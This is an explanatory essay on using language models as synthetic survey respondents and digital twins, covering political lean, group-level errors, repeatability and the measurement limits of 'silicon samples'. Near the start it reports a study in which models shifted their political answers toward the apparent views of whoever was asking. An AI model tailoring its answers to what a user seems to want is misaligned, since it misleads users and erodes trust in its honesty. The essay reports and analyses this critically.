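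They then changed only who was asking. On the 500 most partisan questions, the models were closer to Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. When the prompt began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," that share fell to between 14% and 43%. When the asker was a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%. The options stayed the same throughout, so a preference for certain letters cannot explain the change.

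Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the models adapt to whoever appears to be asking. When the prompt didn't say who was asking, 75% of the models' responses identified the Democratic answer as the one the person wanted to hear. The models may instead have treated the opening words as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models that started furthest to the left also shifted the most to the right, whereas models with firm views should have resisted. This is weak evidence, because the same pattern would appear if all the models followed the same instruction and ended up in roughly the same place. Under either explanation, the 2023 finding of a left lean still holds for a survey question asked without context, but it is a poor guide to the answers a user who has mentioned their politics will get.

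Santurkar's team left open whether multiple-choice results carry over to ordinary written answers. In 2026 The Washington Post asked six leading models political questions. Most took left-leaning positions, including models marketed as conservative, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases.

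OpinionQA covers only the United States. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models with the World Values Survey and found them closer to opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile than in Myanmar or Egypt.

### What it could mean to represent diverse views

Whether a lean is a fault depends on what the model is for. Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model could represent diverse views. Under "Overton pluralism", named after the range of ideas the public finds acceptable, it gives all the reasonable answers to a question. Under "steerable pluralism", it answers faithfully from any perspective the user chooses. Under "distributional pluralism", it gives each answer as often as a particular population does, which is what Santurkar's score measures.

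A model can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. Suppose 60% of a country supports a new tax and 40% opposes it. A chatbot that explains both positions to everyone shows the range of views, but a pollster could not recover the 60–40 split from its answers. A chatbot that argues for the tax in six out of ten conversations and against it in the other four matches the split, but each user hears only one side, picked by chance. A chatbot that defends the tax by default and makes the opponents' case well when asked is steerable, though most users would never hear that case.

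Steerability is also too weak a standard for survey research, because a synthetic sample has to match the distribution of answers within each group. Under steerability, an answer counts as faithful if it is consistent with the chosen perspective, so a thousand synthetic Republicans could give identical answers and all pass. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined groups invite this kind of stereotyping.

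Developers have good reasons not to make a chatbot mirror the population. If a fifth of the public believes something false, a chatbot that matched the public would state it in a fifth of its answers, and it would repeat common prejudices at the rate people hold them. It is also unclear which population a chatbot with users worldwide should match. Santurkar and colleagues themselves advise developers not to treat a high score on OpinionQA as a goal.

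Setting out the range of reasonable views avoids these problems and seems a better test of fairness for a chatbot that people consult about politics. But someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and a broad list can make a fringe position look as well supported as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. A chatbot that adapts to its user's politics, as the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment appeared to, would fail this test even if its answers were balanced on average, because conservatives and progressives would each hear mostly their own side.

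## Newer models, richer profiles and the use of models in place of people

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, whose polls supplied the questions for OpinionQA, published its own test of synthetic surveys. The respondents were digital twins, each based on a real person's earlier answers or interview as well as demographic facts. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and five colleagues at Pew, 2026) compared the results with high-quality polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same study, reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal. Bisbee's team had found much the same in ChatGPT three years earlier.

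Both faults could have a single cause. Suppose a model gives every person the likeliest answer for someone of that description.

| Invented support for a policy | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, people | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| First policy, model | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Second policy, people | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Second policy, model | 100% | 100% | none |

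The model overstates the gap on the first policy and shows none on the second. Yet always giving the most likely answer is the best way to predict individuals' views. In a group with 60% support, always answering "support" is right for 60% of people, while drawing answers at random in the true proportions is right for only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. A company could therefore make its twins better at predicting individuals while making its polls less accurate.

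Pew relies on a panel of real people for its surveys, so it has a stake in the result, but academic researchers have reached similar conclusions.

### What a detailed profile adds

Researchers at Columbia Business School measured how much the extra personal information helps. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) covers 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Each twin was a language model given one person's previous answers to more than 500 questions. The average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the actual people was only 0.20.

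The team also ran the model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with less information. The study had 1,784 participants. The scores below come from InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | – |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | – |
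| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with the full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model achieved 88% of the full twin's advantage over random answers when it was given no information about the person. Demographic facts added another 10%, and the hundreds of other answers added less than 2%.

The correlations make the profiles look somewhat more useful, because they reflect how well the model predicts which people will give higher answers than others. Squaring the correlations shows that the model's predictions account for about 2% of the variation in people's answers with demographic facts and 4% with the full profile. No twin could reach 100%, since people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice, but that can explain only a small part of the shortfall.

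According to InternetUA, much of the personal detail made the twins more like demographic stereotypes rather than more individual. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political and religious views. Compared with the real participants' answers, theirs indicated more trust in other people, more comfort with algorithmic hiring and targeted advertising, and less time spent on TikTok and Netflix.

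In tests with logical traps or objective facts, the twins behaved more rationally than the people they were modeled on. They copied human irrationality only where they could draw on classic studies in the training data. This is a serious problem for psychology experiments on twins, which may reproduce a well-known bias because the training data describes it and miss one that nobody has described yet.

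Verasight also tried adding information in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* The company sells surveys of human panels, so it benefits when synthetic ones fail. Its researchers added voter-file data and people's stated attitudes, had the model reason step by step, and switched to a better model. None of this reliably improved accuracy across questions. Estimates of Donald Trump's job approval got worse in one of the richer setups, and answers about immigration remained far off in all of them. Verasight's explanation is that a regression learns from survey data how strongly each trait predicts an answer, whereas nobody has fitted the prompted model to those relationships.

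### Errors about groups

A synthetic sample that is wrong about individuals may still be useful if it is accurate about groups. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested group-level accuracy with three leading models and ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average.

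That is a demanding comparison, because someone who uses a model instead of a survey doesn't have the real average. But it applies directly when people take a published poll and ask a model to break the result down by group, as they are often tempted to do. Suppose a group's true average is 5 points above the overall one. A model that puts it 12 points above has the direction right but is off by 7, while the overall average is off by 5. If a model gets the overall average right, its estimate for a group is less accurate than that average whenever it more than doubles the group's difference from the average or reverses it.

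Ratto found larger errors for people with less education, with lower incomes or without work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Depending on the topic, the models either compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups, as in the invented table above, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions, differences in people's access to services disappeared from the models' answers. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, as ChatGPT and Falcon had erred in opposite directions about polarization.

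Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, also found weaknesses in subgroup analysis, which supporters of synthetic respondents often call a strength. They tested 18 models against a large survey of American policy opinions. Performance varied substantially between models and depended heavily on prompt wording. Cummins had similarly found that results depended on other choices in the setup.

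The lack of variety has also persisted in models newer than GPT-3.5. Dalloul and Pfeifer (2026) compared five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, with three surveys of inflation expectations. The models' averages came within a percentage point of the human average, according to *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026), an online research digest. In the human surveys, between 44% and 70% of respondents gave an answer more than three points away from the most common one. In the synthetic samples, almost no respondents did. An economist could not use such a sample to estimate how many households expect very high inflation, even though its average is nearly right.

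The Columbia study and Dalloul and Pfeifer's both used models that better ones have since replaced. Ratto's results, from December 2026, are better evidence that newer models still make the errors about groups.

### Repeatability

Bisbee's team had received different ratings from the same prompt three months apart. Steffen Jahn and three colleagues used a survey about plant-based alternatives to meat to examine whether synthetic samples have become more stable. They ran it in three weekly waves, with 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and three human samples from the recruitment platform Prolific, and collected 11,648 observations on 123 variables.

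*Consistently Wrong* (2026), on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, describes a study that generated synthetic respondents in three ways: requesting a whole batch with one prompt, building respondents up sequentially, or first creating diverse personas and then expanding them into a larger sample. It reports that the synthetic samples could become surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results without reproducing the human results equally well.

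The two kinds of success are separate in the mathematics of error. For an average based on *n* independent answers,

expected squared error = bias² + variance / *n*.

Repeating a study reveals only the chance variation in its results, because a bias that stays the same affects every wave equally. Uniform answers reduce that variation, so a synthetic sample can look more reliable than a human one because its members are too alike. With 500 respondents, chance would typically move the average by about 1.1 points from one sample to the next if the standard deviation were 25 points, but by less than 0.4 if it were 8 points.

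Three weekly waves span only two weeks, so the results don't show whether a study's findings would hold after the kind of model update that changed Bisbee's ratings.

### How many people would do better

The same formula gives a way to judge the size of a synthetic sample's error. More synthetic respondents reduce chance variation but leave the bias, so the squared error of a very large synthetic sample is roughly bias². A random sample of *n* people has no bias, and its expected squared error is *σ*²/*n*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of people's answers. The two are equally accurate when

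*n* = (*σ* / bias)².

On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, *σ* is 50 percentage points. If the synthetic estimate is off by 5 points, a random sample of 100 people would do as well. If it is off by 10 points, 25 people would do as well, even if the estimate came from ten thousand synthetic respondents. On a thermometer with a standard deviation of 25, six people would match an estimate that is off by 10.

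Election results show, however, that real polls are not perfectly random samples. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races whose results are now known. The synthetic data missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points, while polling averages from the same day missed by 6.4. (Both figures are root mean squared errors, which give large misses extra weight.) In a close race, a perfectly random sample of about 145 voters would typically miss by 8.3 points, and one of about 245 by 6.4. Polling averages usually combine far more interviews, so most of their error must have come from something other than chance, such as who agreed to answer.

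This is modest evidence that human polls did better, since Verasight has a commercial interest and the number of races was small. It does show that a fair test compares models with the respondents a pollster can actually reach, some of whom may be automated. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Courtney Kennedy, who leads Pew's work on survey methods, describes how someone could earn $30,000 a month by using five automated accounts to fill in paid surveys that anyone can join. Pew instead invites people by mail at randomly selected addresses, and a panel member who cheated this way would earn about $22 a month.

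### Training on surveys and asking for percentages

Bisbee's team had suggested training models on survey data, which in principle addresses uniformity directly. Developers can show a model a question, a group and the answers its members gave, and adjust the model to reduce the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it assigned to each real answer. If 60% of a group said yes and 40% said no, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.67. At a probability of 99% the loss is 1.85, because every "no" adds a large loss. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the human shares, a property that training on human feedback lacks.

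Such training needs surveys, which contain the fewest answers from the groups that models represent worst. It also can't teach a model how people will react to an event that no survey has covered. Training can have side effects too, as when GPT-4.1's political lean changed after it was trained on answers about country music.

A cheaper remedy is to ask the model for a group's whole distribution of answers instead of having it play individual respondents, as Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) do. For example, a researcher might ask what percentage of Republicans over 65 would choose each option. The model's answer can then show that a group is divided, whereas a role-playing model may give the majority's answer every time.

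The result is a set of percentages without individual respondents. For ten questions with five options each, a researcher would get 50 percentages per group, but there are nearly 10 million ways to answer all ten questions. The percentages don't show which opinions go together, which is often what a political scientist wants to know. Role-play produces combinations of answers, but they can be wrong. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. Among other things, they measured how much of the variation in all the answers a single underlying dimension could explain.

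Asking for percentages makes one check easy, even without human data. If a model estimates that 40% of men and 60% of women support a policy, its estimate for all adults has to lie between those figures. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) proposes this test of logical consistency and two others: whether results stay stable when the company updates the model, and whether differences between groups match what experts already know. Failing a test reveals a clear problem, but passing is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. Jahn's samples were stable without being equally accurate, and a model that exaggerates a familiar stereotype could easily satisfy an expert who expects it.

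Researchers can also combine synthetic answers with a smaller human survey. They interview some people, create a synthetic counterpart for everyone in the population of interest, and calculate

estimate = human average + *w* × (synthetic average for everyone − synthetic average for those interviewed).

If the people interviewed are a random sample, the model's bias cancels out because it affects both synthetic averages. The synthetic answers then make the estimate more precise, by an amount that depends on how well they track the real ones. With the best choice of the weight *w*, the number of interviews needed falls by a fraction *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the synthetic and real answers. The Columbia twins' average correlation of 0.20 gives a reduction of 4%, so a researcher who would otherwise interview 1,000 people still has to interview 960. A correlation of 0.7 would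 cut the number by about half.

### Measurement and prediction

Supporters of simulation mostly accept these faults and disagree about how much they matter. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis and colleagues (2025) argue that problems such as bias and lack of diversity can be addressed, and that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies.

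Kennedy's objection, like the ethical one from Bisbee's team, would hold even if AI came to imitate people's answers more accurately, which she allows may happen. She argues that polling gives the public a voice, and that leaders who assume a model already gives the right answer may miss hardships people are experiencing. *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) states the resulting policy: "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys."

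In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) asks what polls are. He distinguishes a measurement, which must concern something that exists and can be quantified, from a forecast of something that hasn't happened yet. He sees nothing wrong with using a model to forecast an election, since predicting a vote count doesn't require talking to voters. But he is baffled by the enthusiasm for silicon samples, and points out that the share of people who would vote for a candidate today is much less real than a count of ballots.

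This distinction determines how anyone could discover a mistake. Officials count the votes after an election, so a bad forecast eventually becomes obvious. There is no such count of how warmly Americans feel toward immigrants, and, as Bisbee's team had warned, anyone who has replaced the survey with a model has no human answers to check it against. A model could pass every test on old questions and then go wrong unnoticed when opinion changes.

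Polls also rely on modeling, since pollsters weight respondents and estimate who will vote. Kennedy acknowledges that some recent election polls were far off because of poor weighting. But weighting changes how much each real answer counts, and a surprising answer can still enter the data. A synthetic respondent's answers are limited to what the model infers from its training and the prompt.

### What an error costs

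The objection about giving people a voice has little force when nobody intends to report the result as public opinion. If a researcher tries out a draft questionnaire on a model and gets a misleading result, the mistake usually wastes only some editing, because real people will answer the final version. Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner (2025), in *LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans*, considered this use for open-ended questions, which are slow and expensive to test on people. They required that the model's text closely resemble what people write and vary in the same way. The Columbia results suggest a further limit, because twins that avoid logical traps may also understand a confusing question that many people would misread. A model is therefore better at suggesting possible problems than at showing that a question has none.

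Mistakes in planning a study are more expensive, because a sample that is too small can waste the entire budget. A small human pilot is often enough to prevent this. If the answers are roughly bell-shaped, a standard deviation estimated from 30 people is typically off by about 13%, whereas ChatGPT's estimate in the polarization example was off by almost half.

For a national average, the acceptable error depends on the decision. A company choosing between two slogans might tolerate an error of 10 points, but a newspaper reporting whether most people support a law could not. The case for simulation is stronger when asking people would be harmful or impractical. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* gives as examples studies that would expose participants to harmful content or trade secrets.

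Reporting the views of a minority is the riskiest use of synthetic respondents and also one of the most tempting. A group that makes up 12% of the population contributes about 120 people to a survey of 1,000, which leaves a margin of error of about 9 percentage points even if the sample is random. A model can generate thousands of synthetic members of the group, but both Pew and Ratto found that models did worse for some minorities, and the small number of real respondents makes those errors hard to detect. Interviewing more members of the group costs more, but it reduces the uncertainty and lets them correct the researcher's assumptions about what they think.
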